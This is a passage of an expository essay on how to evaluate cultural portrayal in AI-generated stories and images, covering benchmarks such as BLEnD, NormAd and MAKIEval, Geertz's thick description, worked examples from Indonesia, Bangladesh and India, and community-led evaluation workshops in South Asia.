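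To study values, researchers compare a model's answers with those of survey respondents. A typical question from the World Values Survey is how important religion is in the respondent's life, from "very important" to "not at all important". The Values Survey Module, which originated with the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions that researchers combine into six scores for a country, including individualism and power distance. Researchers ask the model to answer as someone from a particular country, such as Jordan, and measure how far its answers are from the Jordanian figures. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' profiles for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the survey values.

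Newer models have a similar weakness with everyday norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations). The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimates and averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

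Quizzes and surveys involve no prose. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, start from free text instead, with prompts such as "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person from China having dinner." They generate 500 texts for each prompt. A language model then picks out the dishes, and a program matches each dish to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, so that "Peking duck" counts as the same item in English and Chinese. Suppose that the English texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, and the German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Zhao and colleagues would calculate four measures:

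- Diversity is the number of different items, which is two in English and three in German.
- Granularity is how specific the items are. A book title scores higher than a genre such as science fiction.
- Culture specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt. It is 100% in English and two thirds in German, because *The Hobbit* is British.
- Culture consensus is the number of items that two languages share, divided by the number of different items in both together. Here it is one out of four.

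### From a test score to a story

A test has construct validity if its scores support the way people interpret them. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea from the social sciences to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Measuring a construct relies on assumptions that connect it to what researchers can observe, and Jacobs and Wallach argued that researchers should state and test these assumptions.

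Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI with a framework of four levels. For BLEnD, the levels might look like this:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by portraying Indonesia well.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "knows the everyday habits that Indonesian adults report".
3. The instrument is the set of questions, the local answers and the rule for matching them.
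4. The measurements are the individual results, such as "correct" for an answer about snacks.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the argument, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument without writing out a definition. Writing one out makes it clear that knowing a country's habits is different from portraying the country well. An evaluator needs further assumptions to use a thin score as evidence about stories.

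| Test | What the score measures | What must also hold for stories |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Whether the model gives an answer that local people gave | The model uses this knowledge when nobody asks for it |
| NormAd | Whether the model's verdict matches a label based on an etiquette rule | The rule applies to the scene, and the character would follow it |
| Value survey | How close the model's choices are to a national average | The choices are stable and carry over to the outlook of its characters |
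| MAKIEval | Which catalogued items appear in the texts, and where they come from | The items suit the people and the occasion |

The assumption about BLEnD is doubtful. Bhagat and colleagues found that models can often answer correctly when asked about a detail that they get wrong in a story. Similarly, *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that simple tests of gender bias do not predict how a model behaves when it writes bedtime stories. A high quiz score may not even predict how a model will do on other quizzes. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) points out that such a score is evidence of knowledge about the cultures in the test, but not of how the model would handle a new one.

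The short-answer questions are probably better evidence than the multiple-choice ones, because a writer has to come up with a local snack rather than recognise it among four options. But the short-answer scores may be too low or too high. The scoring program accepts only exact matches, apart from differences such as word endings, because an answer with a similar meaning can still be wrong. A croissant for breakfast, for example, is not the same as cake or bread. When one team had people check a system's answers in Persian, they scored it 18 percentage points higher than the program did. Scores on the older questions may instead be too high, since some systems got every question about China right, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on the test.

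The answer key is also less certain than a percentage score makes it seem. In the original BLEnD, an average of 3.16 of the five local respondents gave the most popular answer to a question. A model can be marked correct for agreeing with one respondent, or marked wrong for an answer that a sixth would have given. In the multiple-choice version, only the most popular answer counts, and one successful team, Pinetree, told its model to favour nationally prominent customs where regions differ. That instruction makes sense for the test, but it would be a bad one for writing a story set in a particular region.

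One item shows a flaw in NormAd. Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and shares the meal with another friend who arrives unexpectedly. The scenario's rule is that it is fine to compliment the food whatever one's taste. This has nothing to do with sharing, so the correct label is "neutral". Someone who can see the rule might work this out, but someone who sees only the word "Mexico" would sensibly answer "yes", and the scorer would mark it wrong.

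In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5% when the prompt included the rule of etiquette and 55.9% when it gave only the country. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.8% to 65.3%. To answer correctly, a model must decide whether the rule applies to the action and, if it does, whether the action follows it. The lower scores alone therefore don't show that the models know the rules poorly. Singh and colleagues tested each decision with a separate question and scored it with Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

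| Model | Decision | J with the rule | J with only the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Does the rule apply? | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Does the action follow it? | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Does the rule apply? | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Does the action follow it? | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Nobody can judge whether a hidden rule applies, so the near-zero scores come from the design of the test. The drop from 0.96 to 0.57 is more informative because it suggests that GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't know some of the customs. The original NormAd score combines both effects.

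MAKIEval comes closest to measuring stories, but Zhao and colleagues intend it for concrete items such as food and books, not for values or moral reasoning. Even with concrete items, a high score can be misleading. If every Chinese character in 500 texts eats Peking duck every night, the culture specificity score is perfect. The diversity score would show the repetition, but neither score would show that the dish is odd for a student eating alone on a Tuesday.

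### Survey answers that change with the form

Value surveys also depend on the assumption that a model's answers reflect something more lasting than the format of the questionnaire. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys with data for 15 countries, then reversed the order of the response options or asked for a number instead of words. Neither change affects what a question means, but changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model is closer to one country than another only because of how the options were formatted.

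Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models show without stating them. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models to choose between the letters in each of 600 pairs. Requiring the models to explain their reasons before rating considerably shifted their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (effect size 0.77), but barely changed their preferences on power distance (0.015). Some results may therefore be stable, but evaluators have to check which ones.

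Another common shortcut is to test one or two of Hofstede's dimensions and draw conclusions about a whole culture. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions and then by smaller sets. The groupings based on few dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping hardly better than chance. This was true of both the human survey data and the models' answers, so the shortcut would be unreliable even if models answered exactly as people do.

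Asking models to answer as residents of a particular country also worked badly. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt optimised by software for the task, the ratio was still 1.94. Part of this gap may arise because the human figures are averages over many people, and averages tend to lie closer together than single answers do.

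Khan and colleagues tested an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They reproduced a ranking of 11 countries when they made the model express a preference, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They caution that their experiments do not make all such surveys invalid, and later work by Eriksson and colleagues supports this. When that team reworded their question and changed the response scale, all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. The results may differ because the tasks do. A request to predict what people in Algeria would answer has a correct response, the survey average, but there is no survey data on what GPT-4o itself thinks about religion. An evaluator who wants to use survey data should probably ask for predictions.

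Human survey answers also need careful interpretation. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese respondents preferred the middle of a rating scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. Part of the difference between two countries' answers may therefore come from how people use the scale.

### What 20 benchmarks take culture to be

These problems are not peculiar to a few tests. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks and sorted them by their idea of culture:

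- Culture as knowledge consists of facts about things such as food and holidays.
- Culture as preference consists of shared attitudes, usually from surveys or ratings.
- Culture as performance, which they also call dynamics, is what people do with language and stories in a particular situation.
- Culture as bias consists of the stereotypes that a model might repeat.

Most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference. Generated stories belong mainly under performance, since the same phrase or gesture can be right in one scene and wrong in another. The review also lists six recurring faults. The numbers below are how many of the 21 benchmarks in its overview have each fault.

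| Fault | Benchmarks (of 21) |
|---|---|
| The material favours Western, urban people who are active online | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes-or-no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries stand for cultures | 6 |
| The key assumes that members of a culture agree | 6 |
| Questions lack historical or social context | 4 |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not fault NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although some of its prompts identify the culture only by a country's name. Nor do they fault BLEnD for assuming agreement, although its multiple-choice version accepts only the most popular answer. The counts are best read as one research group's judgment of where the problems are. The faults concerning annotators and countries are especially serious for stories, because a character lives in a particular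 town and belongs to a particular generation, and an answer key for a whole country may be wrong about both.

### The case for thin tests

Even AlKhamissi and colleagues grant that surveys let evaluators compare populations and models on a large scale. Once the answer key exists, an evaluator can test a new model in hours and give every model the same questions. Another laboratory can repeat the test much more easily than it could repeat a conversation among six readers in Pune, and it can find mistakes in the test, as Singh and colleagues did with NormAd.

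Thin tests can also uncover patterns that no reader of a single story would notice. Zhao and colleagues prompted in English for 500 texts about an American with a favourite book, and 499 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An American who read one of these texts would have no reason to object. Similarly, an insider in one country cannot tell that a model makes 90 societies too similar.

For landmarks, dates and names, a good reference source has more authority than an insider. Somebody who has lived in a city all her life may still misremember when a bridge opened. An evaluator who asks her wastes her time and may add an error.

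Some anthropologists have defended thin description in its own right. John L. Jackson Jr., whom Qadri and colleagues cite, wrote *Thin Description* (2013) about the African Hebrew Israelites of Jerusalem, a community that African American emigrants founded in Israel. He argued that thick description can lead ethnographers to believe they have captured a whole way of life, and he preferred openly partial accounts. Annelise Riles, in *The Network Inside Out* (2000), studied activists in Fiji as they prepared for a United Nations conference on women. She paid close attention to the form of their documents and diagrams instead of treating them only as clues to something deeper. Similarly, an evaluator can report that one novel appears in 499 texts without first forming a theory of what the novel means to Americans.

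This defence holds only if evaluators remember how little a thin test covers. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, published in Communications of the ACM, compares cultural datasets to maps, which are useful to people who know what the mapmaker left out. It adds that every such dataset starts to go out of date as soon as it is collected. An answer key should therefore include a date and a description of the people behind it.

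### Sorting the claims in a passage

A single paragraph usually contains claims of several kinds. Suppose that a model writes this about Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh:

> On the morning of 21 February, a public holiday, Rafiq walked up the steps of the Shaheed Minar in his polished shoes and laid flowers for the soldiers of 1971. Afterwards he met his friends at their usual coffee shop. They laughed about the cricket all afternoon, and everyone agreed that it was a cheerful day.

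An evaluator can sort its claims in six steps.

1. **Write out each claim**, including the implied ones. "Their usual coffee shop" implies that men like Rafiq regularly go to coffee shops.
2. **Ask whether a record could show the claim to be false.** If so, look it up in a reference source, preferably a local and recent one. This covers dates, names, places, laws and past events.
3. **If the claim is about how common something is, look for a survey.** It has to cover the right people, since a figure for all of Bangladesh may not fit young men in Dhaka. The result will be a percentage, and somebody still has to decide how unusual is too unusual.
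4. **If the claim involves a custom, first check that the custom applies to the scene, and then whether the character follows it.** A character who breaks a rule is not necessarily an error, because people do break rules and writers use this.
5. **Take whatever is left to insiders.** This includes moods, connotations and whether a detail matters.
6. **Show them the claims that passed as well.** A detail can be true and still be out of place, like the jasmine in the Indonesian story.

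| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February is a public holiday | Reference source | True |
| The Shaheed Minar honours the soldiers of 1971 | Reference source | False. It honours people who died in 1952 in protests for the Bengali language |
| Rafiq keeps his shoes on | Reference source for the custom, insiders for its meaning here | Mourners customarily go barefoot, so this is a mistake or a deliberate sign of disrespect |
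| He and his friends usually meet in a coffee shop | Survey, then insiders | Possible, but local readers of a similar story expected a tea stall |
| The day is cheerful | Insiders | A reference source can confirm that the day commemorates deaths, but not whether friends might still laugh that afternoon |

A person should do the sorting for now, because automated claim checking and norm matching did poorly on the stories in *JuICE*. The evaluator can mark the mistake about 1971 without asking anybody, and insiders can spend their time on the shoes, the coffee shop and the laughter.

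## Writing an interpretive account of a generated text

Once an evaluator has dealt with the checkable claims in a story, she still has to work out what the remaining details mean to local readers. Geertz is a natural guide, since he compared ethnography to reading a faded foreign manuscript and thought it closer to literary criticism than to code-breaking. He described the work as "guessing at meanings, assessing the guesses" and drawing conclusions from the better ones. He left no recipe, and he denied that techniques such as interviewing and keeping a diary define ethnography. But an evaluator can adapt his practice into five steps:

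1. Record the prompt, the model, the language, the date and anything else that shaped the text. A cliché is a fault in a serious story, but not if the user asked for a parody.
2. Write a thin description of the passage, which someone who knew nothing about the place could confirm from the words alone.
3. Ask what each detail would suggest to a local reader, such as an occasion, a kind of person or an event to come.
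4. Write down several readings that fit the words, including one in which nothing is wrong.
5. Ask insiders about the passage in a way that lets them reject the evaluator's favourite reading.

### Jasmine as a city smell

The story set in Indonesia in which jasmine is a pleasant city smell comes from *JuICE*. *JuICE* gave models the same story prompts for four countries, asked for at most 400 words, and had another model correct the grammar. A story this short has little room to develop a detail, so a smell that appears once is probably there for atmosphere.

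The thin description takes one sentence. For the third step, the evaluator needs to know what the scent suggests, and a similar example in the same dataset is more specific. Its offending words are "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". According to the attached explanation, people scatter jasmine flowers at funerals and use them in washing the body, and Javanese people take a sudden smell of jasmine as a sign that a spirit is present. A reader of the city story might think of a solemn funeral if the smell comes from a flower stall, or of an eerie presence if it comes from an empty street with no flowers in sight.

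Several readings fit the words of the city story:

- The scent is a slip. The model included a flower that many texts treat as pleasant, and nothing else in the story depends on it.
- The scent is an omen. Somebody later dies or a ghost appears, and the character who enjoyed the smell was mistaken.
- The narrator is a visitor who doesn't know the association.
- The scent is harmless. Jasmine also appears at Javanese weddings and in the tea that many Indonesians drink, so a local narrator could enjoy it.

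The rest of the story can rule out some of these readings. The omen reading requires a later event, and the visitor reading requires the story to have a visitor in it. The rest of the sentence also matters for the line about peace, because "typically" often introduces an exception. If the sentence goes on to say that the scent brought no peace that night, the scene is as eerie as a Javanese reader would expect, although the narrator is still wrong about what is typical.

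Suppose the narrator of the city story is a local and the story never mentions the scent again. The two accounts might then read as follows.

| Thin account | Thick account |
|---|---|
| The narrator mentions the scent of jasmine as a smell of the city and describes it as pleasant. | The narrator treats as a simple pleasure a scent that many Indonesian readers, especially Javanese ones, connect with funerals, ceremonies and spirits. These readers expect a rite, a death or a ghost. When none follows, the narrator sounds like somebody who doesn't know the city. |

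Anybody can confirm the thin account by reading the story. The thick account makes further claims, and each of them could be false.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many Indonesian readers connect the scent with funerals or spirits | They mention these when a researcher asks what the smells in the story bring to mind | Most mention weddings, tea or nothing in particular |
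| They make the connection while reading this passage | They stop at the line, or predict a death when asked what happens next | They agree about funerals only after the researcher brings them up |
| The line makes the narrator sound like an outsider | They guess that a foreigner wrote the story, but not when clove cigarettes replace the jasmine | They make the same guess about both versions |

The dataset gives some support to the first claim. Its creators kept an error only if both Indonesians who read the text accepted it, so at least two people agreed with the complaint about peace. But at least one of them was responding to somebody else's complaint, and such agreement is weaker evidence than an unprompted reaction.

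Published research can provide independent evidence about the funerals. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes a way to extract claims about Indonesian culture from journal articles. It warns that some members of a group may not practise its traditions and that findings can go out of date. An article on funeral rites could therefore confirm that mourners use jasmine, but not that a student in Jakarta thinks of mourners when she smells it.

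### A text without an author

Geertz's method seems to require that someone meant something. The boy in Ryle's example winks deliberately, and *Culture in the Code* (2026), which applies Geertz to AI, ties thick description to intention as well as to social meaning. A novelist from Java who describes jasmine on a street corner may remember the smell from her grandmother's funeral, and she has some reason for including it. A language model has no such memory, and no lived intention of the usual kind for an interpreter to recover. If an evaluator asks the model why it chose jasmine, the answer will be more generated text rather than a recollection.

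People with intentions are still involved in producing the text. The omen is a much better reading if a user asked for a ghost story than if she asked for a cheerful description of a market. The prompt is often the closest thing to an author's plan, which is a good reason to record it first.

One reply is that Geertz wanted to explain the shared system of meanings that lets people communicate, not what anyone privately intends, as the sociologist Simon Susen argues in a 2024 reassessment of Geertz. Geertz also borrowed the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea that writing preserves what somebody said, not the event of saying it. The sheikh who helped Cohen was long dead when Geertz published his account of the sheep raid, but Geertz could still interpret what the sheikh had done.

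This reply is only a partial answer. Ricoeur was thinking of words that a speaker intentionally put into the world, and Cohen wanted his sheep. A generated story has no one in Cohen's position, but it does have readers, and the meanings they find in it can still be studied. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) describes meaning as depending on the interpreter's background and on when and where the interpretation takes place. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, in *Taming Cultural Fractals*, similarly argue that cultural alignment is something users attribute to a system in a particular situation. They recommend that developers evaluate it with ethnographic methods and feedback from culturally diverse users.

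An evaluator who accepts this should write "Javanese readers take the scent as an omen" rather than "the model uses the scent as an omen", since the second sentence implies a plan that may not exist. However, an account of how readers respond to jasmine doesn't explain why the model wrote about it, so it does little to help a developer prevent the next mistake.

### Can anyone show that a reading is wrong?

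Critics often say that Geertz's interpretations are impossible to test. Geertz himself complained that interpretive writers tend to present their readings as self-validating, so that a reader either sees the point or doesn't, and he thought that this "just will not do" for a science. But he preferred to speak of "appraisal" rather than verification. He rejected coherence as a test, because a swindler's story can be perfectly coherent. He asked instead whether an account distinguishes real winks from twitches and parodies, and whether its underlying ideas keep producing defensible readings of new cases.

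These standards still leave much to the evaluator's judgement. Zaporowski (2010), in *Thick Description and the Crisis of Representation*, defends Geertz on the grounds that a thick description never claims to be complete and that its author can revise it after feedback. This defence works only if some feedback would make the author revise the description. An evaluator can commit herself by writing down the evidence against each claim, as in the table above, before she speaks to any readers.

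She should then search for counterexamples. For the jasmine, she could look for Indonesian fiction in which the scent is simply pleasant, and interview people who seem least likely to share the association, such as teenagers or florists. If the exceptions are mostly readers from outside Java, she should narrow the claim to Javanese readers. If the exceptions come from across Indonesia, "many Indonesian readers" may be too strong.

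The same search helps with the objection that Geertz treats cultures as uniform. Critics of his essay on cockfighting in Bali complain that he explains what the fights mean to "the Balinese", as if they all felt alike. His theory is more careful. In his account, the sheep raid went wrong because three groups understood it differently, and he called it "palpable nonsense" to think that a typical small town contains the essence of a nation. He saw villages as places where anthropologists work rather than as their object of study.

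Evaluators can easily generalize from a few readers to a whole country, or misjudge which cultural group a detail points to. The explanation in *JuICE* cites the words *kakek* and *pendopo* as evidence that the story about peace has a Javanese setting. A *pendopo* is a pavilion typical of Javanese architecture, but *kakek* is the ordinary Indonesian word for "grandfather", so it is poor evidence of a Javanese family.

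### Who speaks for the readers?

Another objection is that ethnographers speak for the people they describe. Clifford (1983), in *On Ethnographic Authority*, wrote that no "sovereign scientific method or ethical stance" can guarantee the truth of the images that peoples form of one another. He thought ethnographers could at least struggle to avoid portraying others as abstract and outside history. A decade earlier, Geertz wrote that he wanted to converse with the people he studied, not become one of them, and admitted that his descriptions were an anthropologist's and not theirs. The admission is honest, but the anthropologist still decides what the final description says.

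Researchers partly address this with member checking, in which they show an account to the people it describes and ask for corrections. The evaluator would show her thick account to the Indonesians she had interviewed, preferably in Indonesian, and ask what she got wrong. But people may agree out of politeness, or reject an accurate account because it is unflattering. She can reduce the first problem by presenting the rival readings together without revealing which one is hers. The interviewees' answers are evidence about the account, but they don't settle whether it is right. Insiders have more influence when they draw up the evaluation categories themselves in group workshops.

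An open record of the analysis lets other people check the evaluator too. It should include the prompt, the whole story, the readings the evaluator rejected, some background on each reader, and the readers' own words in the original language. In *JuICE*, a model rewrote the annotators' explanations in consistent English, and that kind of polishing can hide hesitation. Susen points out that an interpretation open to challenge can become stronger by taking in what other people notice.

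### What a single passage leaves out

Even if all these checks succeed, the evaluator could still misjudge how much the jasmine matters. The line she found might be the only one of its kind in a hundred stories, or one of sixty. The anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano uses the term "textual illusion" for treating a text as an independent object, cut off from how it came about and what it does. *Textualización, mistificación y el poder de la estructura* gives Geertz's picture of culture as an assemblage of texts as an example. Close reading of a generated passage carries the same risk. A reader who finds nothing wrong with a passage also can't tell what a person would have written without the model's help.

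Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this in an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, recruited online, who had all lived their whole lives in the country of their birth. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Whenever these participants paused, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey, which they could accept by pressing a key. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided.

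The researchers then converted the 472 texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how similar the Indian and American texts on each topic were. They also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
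| Correct guesses of the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |

Agarwal and colleagues also compared aided texts from one country with unaided texts from the other, because similarity alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing (effect size 0.22) more than they brought American writing closer to unaided Indian writing (0.12). Both effects are small. The suggestions also made writers within each country more alike, so part of the change is a general loss of variety. Better grammar is an unlikely explanation, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

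The email result is striking because a request for leave doesn't have to mention any food or festival that reveals the writer's country. With suggestions, the program did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right about 55% of the time. But there were few emails, and the significance tests for similarity overstate how certain the result is, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations even though each text appears in many pairs.

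People's choice of topics changed less clearly. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). For food, the model usually suggested one of two dishes first. Three Indians who had suggestions chose one of these, sushi, as their favourite, and none who wrote unaided did.

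Agarwal and colleagues had to read the texts to interpret the numbers. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, while a writer with suggestions described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unaided essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an aided one praised "rich flavors and spices". The researchers note that descriptions of Diwali like the aided writer's are not incorrect, and an Indian reader who saw only one of them might have no complaint.

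The contrast is less clear than their summary suggests. They report that firecrackers disappeared from the Diwali essays written with suggestions, but their example of such an essay includes oil lamps and fireworks, and the biryani essay written with suggestions names the Hyderabadi variety. A few pairs of essays can illustrate a loss of detail, but measuring it would require counting the specific details in every essay.

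## Drawing up evaluation categories with the people described

Someone has to decide which details in an essay about biryani matter before anyone can count them. Researchers usually decide this themselves, and some of their categories fit badly. For example, evaluators of AI-generated images often measure diversity by skin tone, but Qadri and colleagues point out that people in many cultures may not group themselves that way. Qadri's team asked people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to judge images of their own cultures, and based the categories of thick evaluation on their answers.

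### Workshops in three countries

Qadri and colleagues recruited participants through local research partners, who advised them on which social differences mattered in each country. Eleven took part in Sri Lanka, eleven in Pakistan and fifteen in India. They came from many regions and spoke many languages, but 30 of the 37 were under 35, and only six had no education beyond secondary school.

The study had four stages:

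1. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore.
2. A researcher generated images from the prompts. Each participant then commented alone on whether the images represented their culture well.
3. Participants met for workshops of about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India. They discussed what they wanted from such images, revised their prompts with an AI model, and talked over the results.
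4. The researchers transcribed the discussions, grouped similar comments into themes, and settled their own disagreements by talking them through. Social scientists call this reflexive thematic analysis.

Because participants commented alone first, the researchers had a record of what each person thought before hearing the others. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they judged scenes they knew. But a prompt that names a landmark probably leads a model to produce a postcard-like image, and the complaints may therefore be weaker evidence of how it would draw an ordinary kitchen.

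Qadri and colleagues derived five dimensions of representation from the comments and discussions. The participants supplied the judgements, but the researchers named and defined the dimensions.

| Dimension | Example from the study | What a factual check could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness: a particular thing looks wrong | Participants could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure | Whether the tower looks right | Almost nothing |
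| Missingness: something that people expect is absent | A Sri Lankan woman saw no beaches in any image, although "we are an island" | How many images include a beach | What people expect to see |
| Specificity: whether details belong to the right subculture | A woman from Assam thought the saris looked northern, or "mainstream India" | Where a style of sari comes from | Whether the difference matters in this image |
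| Coherence: whether the parts fit together and fit local norms | A woman from Punjab objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | Whether the gurdwara allows boats | What behaviour suits the place |
| Connotation: what an image suggests beyond what it shows | A Pakistani man complained that everyone in the images had a beard | How many Pakistani men have beards | What so many beards suggest about Pakistan |

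Connotation is thick in Geertz's sense, and coherence usually is too. One participant in Pakistan said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but the women in the image wore jewellery and looked as if they had come for a picnic. An outsider could describe the clothes and the building correctly without seeing that the jewellery made the protest look like an outing. Other problems of coherence are easier to check. For example, a survey could test the claim, made by the woman who objected to the boats, that women in Punjabi villages no longer cover their heads.

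Missingness and specificity are partly thick and partly thin. A program can count beaches, but the woman who noticed they were missing also noticed the absence of post offices and railway stations, which few outsiders would think to look for. Only incorrectness is mostly thin. Qadri and colleagues suggest that thin methods suit it best, but treat this as a hypothesis for later research.

A dimension's name partly determines whether it carries a value judgement. "Incorrect", "missing" and "incoherent" all imply a fault, so they resemble Williams's thick concepts. "Specific" is mild praise, and "connotation" is neutral. One Indian participant associated saris with a traditional view of women, and someone else could agree with her and like the image because of it. The names matter if an evaluator turns the dimensions into questions. A rater who notices that there are no beaches but doesn't mind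 has no good answer to "Is anything missing?", just as Nikhil had no good answer to "Is this passage romanticised?" It would be better to ask the rater what she expected to see, and then whether its absence makes the image worse.

### Knowledge that participants could not put into words

Participants often knew that an image was wrong before they could explain why. Several could only say "there's a vibe", and one said "there's an energy". The reasons they did give could be very small details, such as how people sit in a certain place, the potholes in a street or the birds above a particular mosque. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a rubric cannot always capture such knowledge.

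A "vibe" could also be a vague dislike that nobody else shares. To check, a researcher could ask insiders separately which images feel wrong. If they choose the same ones, they probably share some knowledge, even if none can state it. Discussion may then help them state it. A Sri Lankan participant said that five people would each point out different elements of the same image, and that they would all notice more the next time.

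Participants thought that outsiders would judge their cultures badly and might mistake a stereotype for an accurate portrayal. They applied this to themselves too. A man in Pakistan said that he would evaluate images of Africa based on the biased view he already had. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how well outsiders actually judge.

Living in the same country was not always enough either. In the Pakistan workshop, a man said people in Skardu, in the far north, celebrate the festival of Nauroz for ten days and hold a contest to see whose egg breaks. A woman from Gilgit, also in the north, celebrated it with music and sports. A third participant had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. An evaluator who recruits Pakistanis to judge a story about Nauroz could easily end up with nobody who has celebrated it.

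The study's authors acknowledge its limits. They did not choose the sample to represent South Asia, and they do not claim that people elsewhere would arrive at the same five dimensions. The participants also disagreed about what they wanted, and those in Pakistan argued over whether images should flatter their cities or show them realistically.

### From images to stories

Qadri and colleagues believe that their approach could apply to text, but they leave open how it would have to change. A single sentence brings out several differences. Suppose that a model writes this in a story set in Lucknow, a city in northern India:

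> Priya bent to touch her mother-in-law's feet, a traditional Indian sign of respect, and said, "Good morning, Sunita."

The custom is real, so a fact-checker would accept the sentence. An insider might still object, mostly for reasons that would not apply to a picture.

A picture could show the gesture, but the sentence also has a narrator who explains it. The explanation is natural if the narrator is an American friend of Priya's, but if Priya is the narrator, it makes her sound like a stranger in her own family. Narrators and characters can also be mistaken, so an evaluator has to work out who is making a claim before marking it incorrect.

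The explanation also implies a reader who needs it, perhaps somebody in Toronto. A reader in Lucknow doesn't, and she may feel that a story about people like her was written for somebody else. One of the Pakistani participants reacted similarly to the images, saying, "I don't know what they think of us." If the prompt doesn't specify the intended reader, raters will imagine different ones and may disagree about the explanation for that reason alone.

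Another quality to evaluate is register, or how well the wording suits the occasion and the relationship between the speakers. In many north Indian families, a daughter-in-law would call her mother-in-law something like "Mummyji" and never use her first name. Using it just after touching her feet would clash with the respect shown by that gesture. An evaluator could classify this as a coherence problem, but raters who had only discussed pictures might not think to look for it.

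The language of the story also matters. In Hindi, the explanation of the gesture would be absurd, because almost every reader would know the custom. If Priya went on to ask how Sunita was, the model would also have to choose among three Hindi words for "you", which differ in respect and intimacy. English uses "you" for all three. A model could therefore handle the same plot well in English and badly in Hindi, and readers of one version cannot judge the other.

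Missingness and specificity change because text can leave things out. An image of a sari has to show a colour and a drape, but a story can mention "a sari" and let readers imagine the rest. This gives vague writers an advantage, since raters cannot find mistakes in details that aren't there. Any short story set in Lucknow will also leave out most of the city, so an omission is a fault only if local readers would expect the detail, such as a host offering her guests tea.

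An evaluator could add register and intended reader to the five dimensions. But these additions come from reasoning about one invented sentence, and readers of real stories might care more about something else. It would be safer to hold new workshops using stories, or at least to collect comments from local readers first, as Bhagat and colleagues did in India.

### From a vague concept to a rubric

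A rater needs more specific criteria than broad dimensions to judge an image of a particular drum. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues worked with three communities to write such criteria. They followed Wallach and colleagues' framework, in which researchers define a concept explicitly before building a test for it, and they involved community members in the definition step. People can then argue about what the test should measure without knowing how to build it.

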